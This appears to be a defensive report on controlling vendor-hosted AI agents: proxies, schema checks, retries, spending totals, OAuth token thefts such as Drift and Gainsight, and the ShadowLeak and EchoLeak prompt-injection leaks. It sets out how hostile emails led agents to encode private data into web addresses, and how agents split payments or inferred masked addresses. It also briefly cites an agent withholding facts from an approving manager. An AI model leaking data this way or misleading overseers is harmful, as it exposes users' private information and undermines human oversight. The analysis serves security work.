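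The rate was zero with the proxy because a model can't choose a tool it isn't offered. The real findings are the rates for prompts, which probably overstate the problem today. Two of the models are small, newer models may follow such instructions better, and the test forced each model to pick some tool. Still, the spread between 4% and 37% supports Uppala's argument that a customer can't assume a given model will comply. A customer has even less basis for that assumption when the vendor chooses the model and may change it.

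The filter added only about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request on one machine. Compared with the prompt, it raised Llama's success rate on 140 permitted requests from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, even though the proxy didn't refuse any permitted call.

Uppala's proxy checks the type of tool but not the details of the call, so an agent that may issue refunds can issue one of any size. The proxy can hide only the tools that the agent gets through it. The retailer could remove its refund API from the marketing agent's list of tools, but the agent would still have the vendor's built-in mailer.

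### What the filters miss

OBPE doesn't control the agent's final answer. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full proxy, the answer contained a protected email address that the agent had never received. The agents had worked it out from the person's name and the organisation's usual address format. Some gave the address while explaining that they could not disclose it.

In another trial, the agent couldn't read a masked email field but could still search by it. It searched for "@partner" and got two matches, then "yara" and "singh" and got one match each. The proxy hid the addresses, but the agent could infer parts of them from the number of matches. The engineers suggest rounding the counts or limiting how many searches an agent can make, but they tested neither.

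The released prototype also lacks rules about time or totals. Redpanda's production system has them, but the engineers published no results for it. The prototype can hold a call for approval but can't resume it afterwards.

The largest practical gap may be in the connector, which can protect only the fields listed in its description of a system. If that description leaves out an action or a field, the policy doesn't cover it, and the proxy has to refuse it or leave it to some other control. Many tools lack the necessary description. *If Agents Were Angels* cites a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers declared what their replies would contain.

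### When a tool changes after approval

Even a complete description goes out of date. Suppose the retailer's refund API accepts an order number and an amount and always returns the money to the original card. A developer then adds an optional field for a different account. Every old request still works, but an injected instruction can now send a refund to a stranger, and a rule that checks only the amount will let it through.

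Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *SchemaCaps*, propose a test for updates of this type. A tool's schema is the formal description of the inputs it accepts. Let *S* be the old schema, *S′* the new one, and [*S*] the set of calls that *S* accepts. Developers usually consider an update compatible if every old call remains valid:

[*S*] ⊆ [*S′*]

That protects programs from breaking, but it places no limit on what the new version adds. The proposed test looks at *K*, the inputs that determine what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. If π<sub>*K*</sub>[*S*] is the set of values those inputs can take, an update passes when

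π<sub>*K*</sub>[*S′*] ⊆ π<sub>*K*</sub>[*S*]

In other words, the new version must not accept any value for these inputs that the old version would have refused. The refund update passes the compatibility test but fails this one. If an update fails, the proxy hides the tool from the agent and refuses calls to it until a person approves the change. By default, the proxy treats every input as part of *K*, so a developer can't avoid the check by giving an input a harmless-sounding name.

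To find out whether such updates happen, Ameur and colleagues compared 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers and found 1,197 changes to the inputs of existing tools. Of these, 580 were compatible in the usual sense, and 412 of the 580 widened at least one input. Many of the widened inputs were minor, such as a limit on the number of results. In their own review, the researchers found at least 76 changes that added or widened an input that carried real authority. In one, a tool for running commands began letting the agent choose the command interpreter.

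These figures show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. An automatic labeller flagged 84 changes as serious, but none were in the official servers and 62 were in just two packages. The test would have required 645 new approvals over the 21 months, compared with 1,197 if people had to approve every change to a tool's inputs. That is still a lot, and people may start approving changes without reading them.

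Ameur and colleagues also examined eight products that connect to MCP tools or scan them. They found none that asked for new approval when a tool's inputs widened, though they could not tell for two of them. In staged attacks with a scripted agent, their proxy blocked every widening it could detect. It missed a tool whose behaviour changed while its schema stayed the same.

This rule would help the retailer with tools from other suppliers that the agent reaches through the proxy. For its own API, the retailer can update the connector whenever it adds a field, and refuse unknown fields until then. Neither method covers tools inside the vendor's platform. If the vendor lets its mailer send attachments, for example, the changed schema never passes through the proxy.

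### When the reply never arrives

A proxy can also make a correct decision and then have no record of whether it was carried out. Suppose it approves a $400 refund and forwards the request to a payment company, but the request times out with no reply. The timeout is the same whether the request was lost on the way and the shopper was never refunded, or the company paid the refund and its reply was lost.

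*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) compares four policies for what a checkpoint should do after an error. The experiments used scripted requests and synthetic suppliers, which were small local programs standing in for outside services, with no live agents or language models. Each policy was tested on 50 variations of each of 12 scenarios, for a total of 2,400 episodes. A separate ledger recorded every action a supplier actually carried out.

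One policy was to try another supplier after any error. When the first supplier timed out before acting, this policy completed each of the 50 requests once. But when the first supplier had acted and its reply was lost, the second supplier repeated the action in all 50 cases. It also repeated the action in all 100 cases where the first supplier had acted but returned an invalid reply or one without the required evidence.

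A more cautious policy tried another supplier only after a definite refusal. It never caused two suppliers to carry out the same request, but it completed none of the 50 requests in which the timeout came before any action, because it had no information showing that a retry was safe.

The experiment is better understood as a demonstration that a checkpoint which retries elsewhere after a lost reply will duplicate the action than as an estimate of how often this happens in practice. All 50 variations repeated the same fault with different data, so their results were bound to agree. Waghmare and Sufi also built a simple version of the cautious policy from standard parts, and it did as well as their own system.

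The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a reference number that lets a supplier recognise a repeated request and return the earlier result without acting again. Both the checkpoint and the supplier have to handle it correctly. When the supplier ignored the key, a retry with the same supplier duplicated the action in all 50 cases. In another experiment, the researchers shut down the checkpoint after a supplier had acted but before its reply arrived. When the checkpoint had kept its records only in memory, it switched to a different supplier after restarting and duplicated the action every time.

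*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who tested the approval service) provides some evidence from live models. The study kept the task, the fault and the model the same and changed only what the tool's interface offered. Across three model families, interfaces that made the effects of a call explicit, for example by making a retry safe, reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points. Wang argues that better reasoning can't fully solve the problem, because any model can only guess when two situations look identical but require opposite responses.

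With a vendor-hosted agent, the vendor's runtime may handle retries. If the proxy's answer doesn't reach the agent, the agent may request the refund again under a new key, and the request will look like a new refund. The retailer could have the proxy create the key from the case and order numbers instead of accepting one from the agent. The retailer would then need a way to allow a second, legitimate partial refund on the same order.

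### One payment in five parts

So far, each call could be judged on its own, but a series of acceptable calls can still have an unacceptable outcome. In an example from the research company Forrester, a business caps transactions at $1,000. An agent is asked to pay $5,000, so it makes five transfers of $1,000.

A proxy can stop this with a running total, as it could with the two $300 refunds on one order. It allows a new transfer only if that transfer plus the amount already paid towards the invoice is at most $1,000.

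| Transfer | Amount | Proxy that judges each call alone | Total so far | Proxy that keeps a total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | Allows | $0 | Allows |
| 2 | $1,000 | Allows | $1,000 | Refuses, since the total would be $2,000 |
| 3 | $1,000 | Allows | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 4 | $1,000 | Allows | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 5 | $1,000 | Allows | $1,000 | Refuses |
| Paid in the end | | $5,000 | | $1,000 |

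The company has to decide what the total is tied to. Forrester describes products that tie each payment to an invoice number and allow only one payment per invoice. This doesn't require knowing the agent's plan. But the proxy should check the invoice number against the company's own records, because otherwise an agent could make five payments by inventing five invoices.

The proxy's total also includes only the payments that pass through the proxy. Suppose the vendor's platform has its own payment connector, and the agent sends $1,000 through the company's API and $4,000 through the connector. The proxy has followed its rule exactly, but its total is $1,000 when the payee has received $5,000. To get the right total, the company would need a ledger that records payments from both routes, and even then the proxy could block only the payments that pass through it.

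Timing causes errors too. In the summer of 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, released Dogwood, a language for writing rules about what an agent has already done. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a timing problem that AWS pointed out. An agent has a limit of $5,000 and requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero when each request arrives, and all three go through. If it adds up requests, the first two bring the total to $4,000 and the rule blocks the third.

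*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls the general problem stale authorisation, which means acting on a permission after the facts behind it have changed. In the paper's example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day. Two agents each ask to spend one more, and both requests pass because each check finds 9 credits spent, so the team ends up spending 11. A manager's approval can also go stale if other spending uses up the budget while the manager is deciding.

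Peng and Wu's solution is to join the check to the payment, so the system either reserves the money in advance or checks again just before paying. In a scripted purchasing test without language models, this prevented violations that occurred under two existing governance tools. The same approach suits payments that time out, which a careful proxy would count as spent until the payment company confirms what happened.

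AWS's commercial agent gateway can already keep running totals. According to its documentation, *Temporal policies*, a rule can count or add up earlier actions over at most 24 hours. The gateway keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count, so an agent that made each of the five $1,000 transfers in a separate session would get them all past the limit. For a vendor-hosted agent, the vendor's platform probably decides when a session begins, so a customer would do better to keep its own total for each invoice.

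### Rules that depend on history

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general form for such rules. The paper's subtitle is "Policies on Paths", and a path is the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task. They write a policy as a function:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here *A* is the agent, *P* the steps it has taken so far, *s*\* the step it proposes next, and Σ a record shared by all of the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed step would break the policy. It must give the same answer for the same inputs so that an auditor can reproduce each decision.

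Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It can forbid an agent to send email altogether, but it can't forbid email only after the agent has read a confidential file. The $1,000 cap on a single transfer also depends on the amount, which is part of *s*\*. A cap on the running total also depends on *P*, and on Σ if several agents can pay the same invoice.

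Some policies give a score instead of a yes or no. One of the paper's examples assigns each kind of data a sensitivity level and scores a message sent outside the organisation by the most sensitive data the agent has read so far. If the scale runs to 4 and the most sensitive data read is at level 3, the score is 0.75. The organisation decides at what score to block the message or ask a person.

When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores:

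*v* = 1 − (1 − π<sub>1</sub>)(1 − π<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − π<sub>*n*</sub>)

If the risks are independent, this is the chance that the step breaks at least one of the policies. The paper acknowledges that many mild concerns can together block a step that no single policy would have blocked. For example, ten policies that each give a score of only 0.1 produce a combined score of about 0.65.

The framework is conceptual, and the paper contains no experiments. Some of the paper's authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that makes a policy engine based on the framework. The engine treats the scores as measures of severity because the data needed to turn them into real probabilities doesn't exist yet.

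For a vendor-hosted agent, the main difficulty is *P*, because the proxy's record of the path leaves out whatever the agent did on the vendor's servers, such as reading the doctor's note. Any policy that depends on a missing step will give the wrong result or will have to assume the worst case for that step.

A customer can hold or refuse an agent's calls to the customer's own API, whatever the vendor provides. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that if a third-party agent provides logs but no way to intercept its actions, the organisation using it can check its behaviour only after the fact. That is true of steps on the vendor's servers, but not of calls to the customer's API.

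### How far a proxy gets with Forrester's tests

The split payment is one of five tests that Forrester proposes for an organisation's controls. The last column of the table below applies each test to an edge proxy.

| Test | Forrester's example | What an edge proxy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Intent preservation | An agent splits a $5,000 payment into five to stay under a $1,000 cap | Refuse the second transfer, if every payment passes through it |
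| Aggregation awareness | An agent looks up 200 customer records one by one and compiles them into a database | Count the records and stop at a limit, if they are in the customer's own systems |
| Cross-agent awareness | Five agents each contact the same person on a day when policy allows one contact | Keep one count for all agents, if the messages go through the customer's mail system |
| Oversight integrity | An agent asks a manager to approve a supplier and leaves out a lawsuit and a failed audit | Hold the order until the manager approves, but not tell what the agent left out |
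| Goal preservation | A user asks for the cheapest suitable hosting provider, and the agent recommends a faster one that costs 40% more | Nothing, since the recommendation involves no forbidden call |

The first three tests only require counting, which a proxy does well when the relevant calls reach it, but the refund agent's record lookups and emails don't go through the proxy.

The other two tests, the fourth and fifth, concern the quality of the agent's judgement. In the fourth, a proxy could reduce the harm by adding facts from the customer's own records to the approval request, such as the result of the last audit, but only facts that someone thought to include in advance. In the fifth, the agent has given poor advice, and the user has to notice.

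Forrester considers third-party agents the hardest case. Most methods of control depend on observing an agent's plan, its individual actions or the path it follows, and a third-party agent may expose none of these. Forrester expects that organisations may sort agents by whether they reveal their plans to an outside policy check. Those that don't would get a lower trust rating and tighter restrictions.

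An organisation doesn't need to see an agent's plan to refuse a payment. Forrester accepts that blocking a tool or a credential is effective when the damage requires a specific interaction that someone can deny. Many of the harms that businesses worry about most require such an interaction. Money has to leave through a payment system, and a thief who wants the order database has to query it. The proxy can refuse the second $1,000 transfer whether the agent split the payment because of an injected instruction, a mistake, or an attempt to be helpful.

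So the two positions disagree mainly about which harms matter. A proxy in front of the refund API deals with most of the risk if the customer mainly fears wrongful refunds, but it does very little if the customer fears that the agent will mislead a manager or email case notes to a stranger. The customer can make the proxy somewhat more effective by setting up the agent so that it can pay people only through the API behind the proxy.

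## Stolen vendor tokens: the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025

Many customers keep their records with another cloud company, such as Salesforce, and the vendor's agent reaches those records with an access token. The agent's calls bypass the customer's edge proxy, and anyone who copies the token can make the same calls. In August 2025 intruders used copied tokens to take data from customers of Drift, an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft.

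Companies put Drift on their websites to talk with visitors. According to Forrester's *The Abyss Of The Salesloft-Salesforce Breach May Reach The Challenger Deep*, Drift also tracks sales leads and updates customer records, which is why it held tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts. The intruders took the tokens from Drift's servers and used them to call Salesforce directly, without needing to trick the agent with a prompt injection. Changing how the agent behaved would therefore not have stopped them.

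### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, to trace the intrusion and published the findings in its *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where developers store code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and obtained the tokens.

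Intruders began stealing data from Salesforce accounts by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report by Google's threat intelligence group (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They copied support cases, customer accounts, user details and sales opportunities. They then searched the copies for passwords and keys to other cloud services, which suggests that they mainly wanted credentials for further attacks.

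Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Far fewer have confirmed a loss. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* counted nearly 40 companies that had publicly said the attacks involved them, including more than 20 cybersecurity vendors.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account by a victim. An intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and, a second later, requested a list of every type of record in it. Over the next few days the intruder counted the records, studied how Cloudflare handled support cases and looked up how much data the API would release. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of the support cases in a single bulk export, which took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. The intruder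 deleted the export job 24 seconds later, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but some had done so. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

### Who noticed, and who revoked the tokens

Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce notified it. They had revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, three days after the export. Zscaler, a security company, received its first alert from Salesforce a week after the thefts had ended. Salesforce had seen Zscaler's Drift token being used from unauthorised network addresses. Zscaler revoked the token immediately, but its security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that this "didn't really matter by that point".

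The suppliers also underestimated the breach at first. Salesloft said it affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Elastic, a software company, had received no notification, but it checked for itself and found that its Salesforce data was safe and that Drift Email had exposed one mailbox.

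Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, fixed secrets that the customer creates. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but it had to ask these customers to revoke their keys, one service at a time.

### Okta and the companies that lost data

The breach is a rough natural experiment because the same intruders tried tokens from the same vendor on companies with different settings. One target was Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access. Okta reports in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that someone tried to get into its Salesforce account with a stolen Drift token and failed. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses, and the attempt came from an unapproved one.

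| Company | Its Drift connection | What the intruders obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | In use, with approved addresses only | Nothing, by Okta's account |
| Cloudflare | In use, and open to the intruders' addresses | Text of support cases, with contact details and 104 API tokens |
| Zscaler | Out of use since July, but the token still worked | Contact details, licensing information and text from some support cases |

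Zscaler had already stopped using Drift for reasons unrelated to security and planned to retire the token by the end of August. Curry said the delay was meant to make sure nothing still depended on the token. He also said Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire.

The comparison can't show how much protection address restrictions give in general. Okta is reporting on itself and sells products for securing tokens. It also differed from the other companies in having required a list of security measures from its critical suppliers since late 2023. A company that had restricted addresses and still lost data would have had little reason to publicise it. Forrester claims more broadly that targeted companies with address restrictions kept their Salesforce data, but it doesn't name or count them.

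The attack was also easy to block. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that the intruders made a short burst of attempts, probably with a single script, and "were not persistent". If they had been more determined, they might have tried to send their requests through Drift's own servers, which they had already entered.

Cloudflare's logs provide some evidence that doesn't depend on Okta. Every Salesforce login that Cloudflare attributed to the intruder came from one of two IP addresses. Salesloft lists both as malicious and says genuine Drift traffic comes only from a separate set of known addresses. A rule that admitted only those known addresses would therefore have blocked all of the intruder's logins that Cloudflare identified. A looser rule might not have worked, because one of the two addresses belonged to Amazon's cloud, where Drift ran.

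### Gainsight: a repeat with older tokens

Three months later, intruders used the same method on customers of Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage their relationships with clients. Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks* says the intruders tested about 250 tokens on 22 October 2025 to see which still worked, then used those between 16 and 19 November. Salesforce noticed requests that carried Gainsight's tokens but didn't come from Gainsight's addresses, and revoked all the tokens on 19 November.

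The next day, someone claiming to be the attacker sent Mandiant a file of 285 tokens, dating from October 2017 to August 2023. Gainsight never found out where they had leaked from, because its logs went back only one year. Gainsight blames the damage on tokens that remained valid until someone revoked or replaced them.

Accounts of the attack differ on its scale and dates. Gainsight's chief executive wrote in *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025) that the company knew of only a handful of customers whose data had been affected, while Cybersecurity Dive reported that researchers were investigating more than 200 cases. The US brokerage regulator FINRA says the unauthorised access began on 23 October.

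Okta used Gainsight too and again reported no harm. But *First Drift, now Gainsight* (Okta, 2025) doesn't report that anyone tried to use Okta's Gainsight token, so the case is not a second test of address restrictions. The paper does report that both vendors had published their address ranges before the attacks, so their customers could have set up the same rule.

### What each control can stop

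Suppose the retailer keeps its order records with a cloud company and gives the refund agent a token for them. The token could be misused in three ways. A thief could copy it and use it from another computer, as happened with Drift and Gainsight. An intruder could take over the vendor's servers and send requests from there. Or the agent could misuse the token, for example because a prompt injection causes it to collect every shopper's address. The entries below follow from how each control works, not from tests.

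| Control | Thief on another computer | Intruder inside the vendor's systems | Vendor's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Address restriction | Stops the thief | No effect | No effect |
| Token bound to a key | Stops the thief, unless the key leaks too | Little effect | No effect |
| Short lifetime | Stops the use of old tokens | Little effect | No effect |
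| Export limit | Slows the theft | Slows the theft | Slows the collection |
| Revocation | Stops further use | Stops further use until the customer reconnects | Stops further use |

Narrow permissions work in all three situations because they don't depend on who is using the token. At Cloudflare, the Drift token could read support cases, although Drift's main job was to put website visitors in touch with the company. If Drift didn't need the cases for that job, removing its access to them would have kept the 104 API tokens from the intruder. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each outside application only the access it needs, and never an administrator's account. Narrow permissions can't protect data the agent needs, such as the contact details of sales leads.

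An address restriction works only if the vendor sends its requests from a fixed range of addresses and the service that holds the data refuses requests from any other address. Okta says many cloud services don't offer this feature. Even where they do, setting it up is slow manual work that needs input from every vendor involved, according to CyberScoop.

The service also has to check the address on every request. According to an Okta support page, Okta's login service checks it only when a user first logs in, not when a token is renewed, so a thief with a renewable token could get around the restriction. An address rule also can't distinguish the vendor's agent from an intruder on the same servers.

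Binding a token to a key addresses the basic weakness of ordinary tokens, which work for whoever holds them. One method is an extension of OAuth called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP):

1. The vendor's software creates a pair of matching keys and keeps one of them private.
2. The service that issues the token ties it to the public key.
3. With each request, the vendor's software uses the private key to sign a short statement that identifies the request and the time.
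4. The service that holds the data checks the signature and refuses the request if it doesn't match the token.

With DPoP, a copied token is useless without the private key, and Bradbury argues that this could have prevented the central problem in the Drift breach. But if Drift had stored its keys in the same cloud environment as the tokens, the intruders might have copied both. Special hardware can sign requests without releasing the key, but an intruder who controls the vendor's servers could still use it to sign requests.

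DPoP also works only if the vendor's software supports it. In February 2024, the compliance software company Vanta told customers to switch off Okta's DPoP requirement because Vanta's product couldn't meet it (Vanta, 2024).

Short token lifetimes would have stopped the Gainsight attack, which relied on tokens at least two years old. But short-lived access tokens alone would not have kept out the Drift intruders. According to The Hacker News, they stole both OAuth access tokens, which give access to the data, and refresh tokens, which last longer and can be used to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

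Gainsight now replaces its tokens every few hours and uses refresh tokens that work only once. A stolen copy of a refresh token fails once Gainsight has used the original. This gives an attacker much less time to use a stolen token, although the export at Cloudflare took less than four minutes.

Expiry can also be so inconvenient that companies abandon it. After the attack, Salesforce began disconnecting Gainsight customers every 30 days until they reauthorised the connection. Krempges (2025), in *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs*, reports that Salesforce dropped the requirement in January 2026 after discussions with Gainsight, because the tokens already renewed themselves. But a fixed limit ends connections that the customer no longer needs, while automatic renewal keeps them open for as long as the vendor's software runs.

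Export limits restrict how much data a token can retrieve in a given time. One query in the report by Larsen and colleagues was for up to 10,000 support cases. At a limit of 100 cases an hour, retrieving them would take more than four days. The Drift intruders had ten days, so a delay like this helps only if someone notices the export before it finishes. Cloudflare's intruder looked up the API's limits before the export, apparently to stay below them. The retailer would therefore want a limit close to what its agent normally needs, and an alert when a token approaches that limit. It would also want to block bulk exports, since an agent that handles one complaint at a time doesn't need them.

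Revocation is the only one of these controls that can end all access, but someone has to notice the problem first. It also stops legitimate work. Gainsight's customers waited about three weeks for their Salesforce connection to return. Google, Zendesk, HubSpot and other companies also cut Gainsight off as a precaution, which left some customers unable to log in through Google.

Reconnecting too early can undo the benefit of revoking tokens. When Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, it asked administrators to log in and reauthorise the connection. Mandiant later dated the intrusion at Salesloft from 22 March to 5 September. Customers who followed the advice may therefore have issued new tokens to a system the intruders could still enter, although Salesloft said at the time that it saw no ongoing malicious activity.

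### Token thefts from AI vendors in 2026

In April 2026 a stolen token led to a breach at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. The token came from Context.ai, whose AI Office Suite let agents act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says Vercel wasn't a customer. But at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have permitted.

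According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to enter the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and decrypted stored settings that Vercel classifies as non-sensitive.

The victims in the Drift case had chosen the vendor and could question it about security. Vercel had no agreement under which it could require anything of Context.ai. Vercel's best chance to prevent the breach was probably a Workspace setting that stops employees from connecting outside applications without approval. Notification was also slow. Context.ai stopped an intrusion in March and informed one customer, but it learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens.

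Context.ai also sells a version of its product that runs in the customer's own environment, and says the incident didn't affect that version. The claim is the vendor's own, but it is plausible because, although agents that customers run themselves also need tokens, a thief would have to break into each customer separately to collect them.

The June 2026 breach of Klue, a vendor whose software gathers information about a company's competitors, was more like Drift. Intruders got in through an old testing credential, according to ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026). VPNCentral's *Klue breach exposes Salesforce CRM data through stolen OAuth tokens* reports that they then installed code in Klue's systems to collect customers' tokens. Klue noticed the intrusion on 12 June, according to Nudge Security's *Klue breach exposes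 Salesforce data across the SaaS supply chain* (2026), and Salesforce cut off Klue's connection on 17 June.

Valence Security lists ten organisations that confirmed their data was stolen. Two of them, Tanium and Sprout Social, had also been victims of the Drift breach. Replacing the Drift tokens could not have protected them, because Klue held its own tokens.

The Klue intruders could run code on the vendor's systems, which also shows how a token theft can become the harder case of an intruder inside the vendor. Address restrictions would still have blocked use of the tokens from other addresses. But if the intruders had sent requests from Klue's own servers, only narrow permissions and export limits would have reduced the loss before someone revoked the tokens.

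## Data that leaves from the vendor's own servers: the ShadowLeak finding

The Drift intruders needed a copy of a token, but in 2025 the security company Radware showed that an attacker could get private data out of a mailbox without one by misleading an agent that already had access. The agent was Deep Research, a mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. If a user had connected it to Gmail and let it browse the web, a hostile email could lead it to send personal details to the attacker. According to Radware's advisory *ShadowLeak* (2025), the data left directly from OpenAI's servers, so the customer had no trace to examine.

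Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published the finding on 18 September.

Researchers demonstrated this attack, but nobody is known to have used it on a real victim. A Radware spokesperson said the company had seen no such use, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. That is only mildly reassuring, because victims would have had almost no way to notice. OpenAI could have searched its records for earlier attacks, but the statement quoted in The Record doesn't mention a search.

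Radware says the final version of its attack worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes an email with the same wording but puts the success rate at 50%. Even the lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can send many emails.

### The path of the data

A longer write-up, Radware's *ShadowLeak*, describes the demonstration, which had five steps:

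1. The attacker's email arrives in an employee's Gmail inbox. The inbox also holds a message from the personnel department with someone's name and home address.
2. The employee asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee.
3. The agent, running on OpenAI's servers, reads both messages through the Gmail connection.
4. The agent encodes the name and address, adds them to the address of a page on the attacker's server, and opens that page with its built-in browser.
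5. The attacker's server receives the request and, with it, the data.

The employee never has to open the hostile email or click a link, and nothing on the screen reveals the request at step 4.

An edge proxy would not have helped, because Google runs the mailbox and OpenAI runs the agent's browser. Even if the company had run its own mail server, a proxy in front of it could only have filtered what the agent read, not blocked the request to the attacker.

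Google's access log, if the company kept one, would show at most that ChatGPT had read some messages, which the employee had asked it to do. The address restriction that protected Okta's Salesforce account would not have helped either, because the real agent was reading the mail from its usual servers.

OpenAI's outbound traffic was the only place anyone could have caught the leak before it reached the attacker's server, and even there the encoding made it hard to recognise. Radware reports that the software carrying out the request received a harmless-looking string instead of a readable name and address.

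OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, states that the agent may not visit or construct arbitrary web addresses, so that it can't leak a secret by putting it in one. In Radware's tests, the agent sometimes refused to open a suspicious address or searched for it instead. But once the agent complied, Radware found no comparable limit on where it could send data. The safeguard may have changed after February or failed to cover every route. A customer would have had to attack the product, as Radware did, to find out.

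The tests in OpenAI's system card would not have revealed the problem. At most 0.51% of the text-based prompt injections succeeded after safety training, but all five kinds of attack in the published results were meant to change what the agent wrote, not to make it send data out.

### EchoLeak and the user's browser

Earlier in 2025, the research team Aim Labs had found a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account. As with ShadowLeak, a hostile email could lead the assistant to put private data into a web address. Copilot then included the address in its answer as the location of an image, and the user's browser, rather than Copilot, opened the address when it automatically tried to load the image.

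Microsoft had set the page to load images only from approved sites. Aim Labs got around this with an approved Microsoft Teams address that fetched content from any other site. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before it became public, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports no known use by attackers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

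The table compares the evidence each attack could leave. Its entries are inferred from the path the data takes, and no logs were inspected to check them.

| Control point | ShadowLeak | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| User's device | The user's question and the finished report | The browser's request, with the data in it |
| Company network | Ordinary traffic to ChatGPT | The same request, if the device is on the network and the company can decrypt its traffic |
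| Edge proxy | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mail provider's access log | At most, that the agent read the messages | At most, that Copilot read the messages |
| Vendor's outbound traffic | The request to the attacker's server | The request that the Teams service passed on |

With EchoLeak, the data went through equipment the customer controlled. After learning of the flaw, a company that kept full records of its employees' web requests could have searched them for the Teams address and perhaps worked out whose data had left. With ShadowLeak, the customer saw neither the agent reading the data nor the data leaving, so it could learn of them only from the vendor's logs.

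EchoLeak would have been much harder to prevent than to detect afterwards. The request went to a Microsoft service that most companies using Copilot would trust, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack.

### What a customer can switch off

A customer can still decide what the agent may read and whether it may use the web. Without the Gmail connection, Radware's attack could not have reached the agent or stolen any mail. Employees would then have to find the relevant messages themselves and paste them into ChatGPT, which defeats much of the purpose of an agent that researches a mailbox.

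Disconnecting Gmail also doesn't protect other connected sources. Radware warns that the same method could work through Google Drive, SharePoint, Teams, HubSpot and other sources, though it demonstrated the method only with email. The risk is greatest where outsiders can add text to a source that also holds private data, as they can with a mailbox.

Administrators of centrally managed workspaces can choose which connected apps each role may use and which actions the agent may take in them, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. For example, they could remove the mailbox connection for the personnel department but keep it for marketing.

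A customer can also give the agent a smaller mailbox, such as one that holds only one project's correspondence. This limits the loss, but the agent's reports will leave out anything stored elsewhere. A read-only connection would not have stopped ShadowLeak, because the agent only had to read the mail and then send the data through its browser.

Turning off web access closes the route that Radware used. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, suggests splitting work that involves sensitive data into two runs. The first searches the web without access to private data, and the second reads the private data without access to the web. The second run therefore can't look up anything it finds, such as an unfamiliar supplier mentioned in an email.

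Private data can reach outside sites even without an attacker. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, ChatGPT can use information from connected sources in its web searches. This makes searches more relevant, but it also means a filter can't treat every private detail in an outgoing request as a sign of theft.

The retailer's refund agent has the same combination of abilities, since it reads case notes and searches the web. OpenAI's guide gives a very similar example, in which an agent reads a CRM record and then searches the web for background on a sales lead. Hidden text on a web page leads the agent to include the record in its next search. The retailer would probably lose little by replacing web access with its own list of known faults, provided the vendor lets it turn browsing off.

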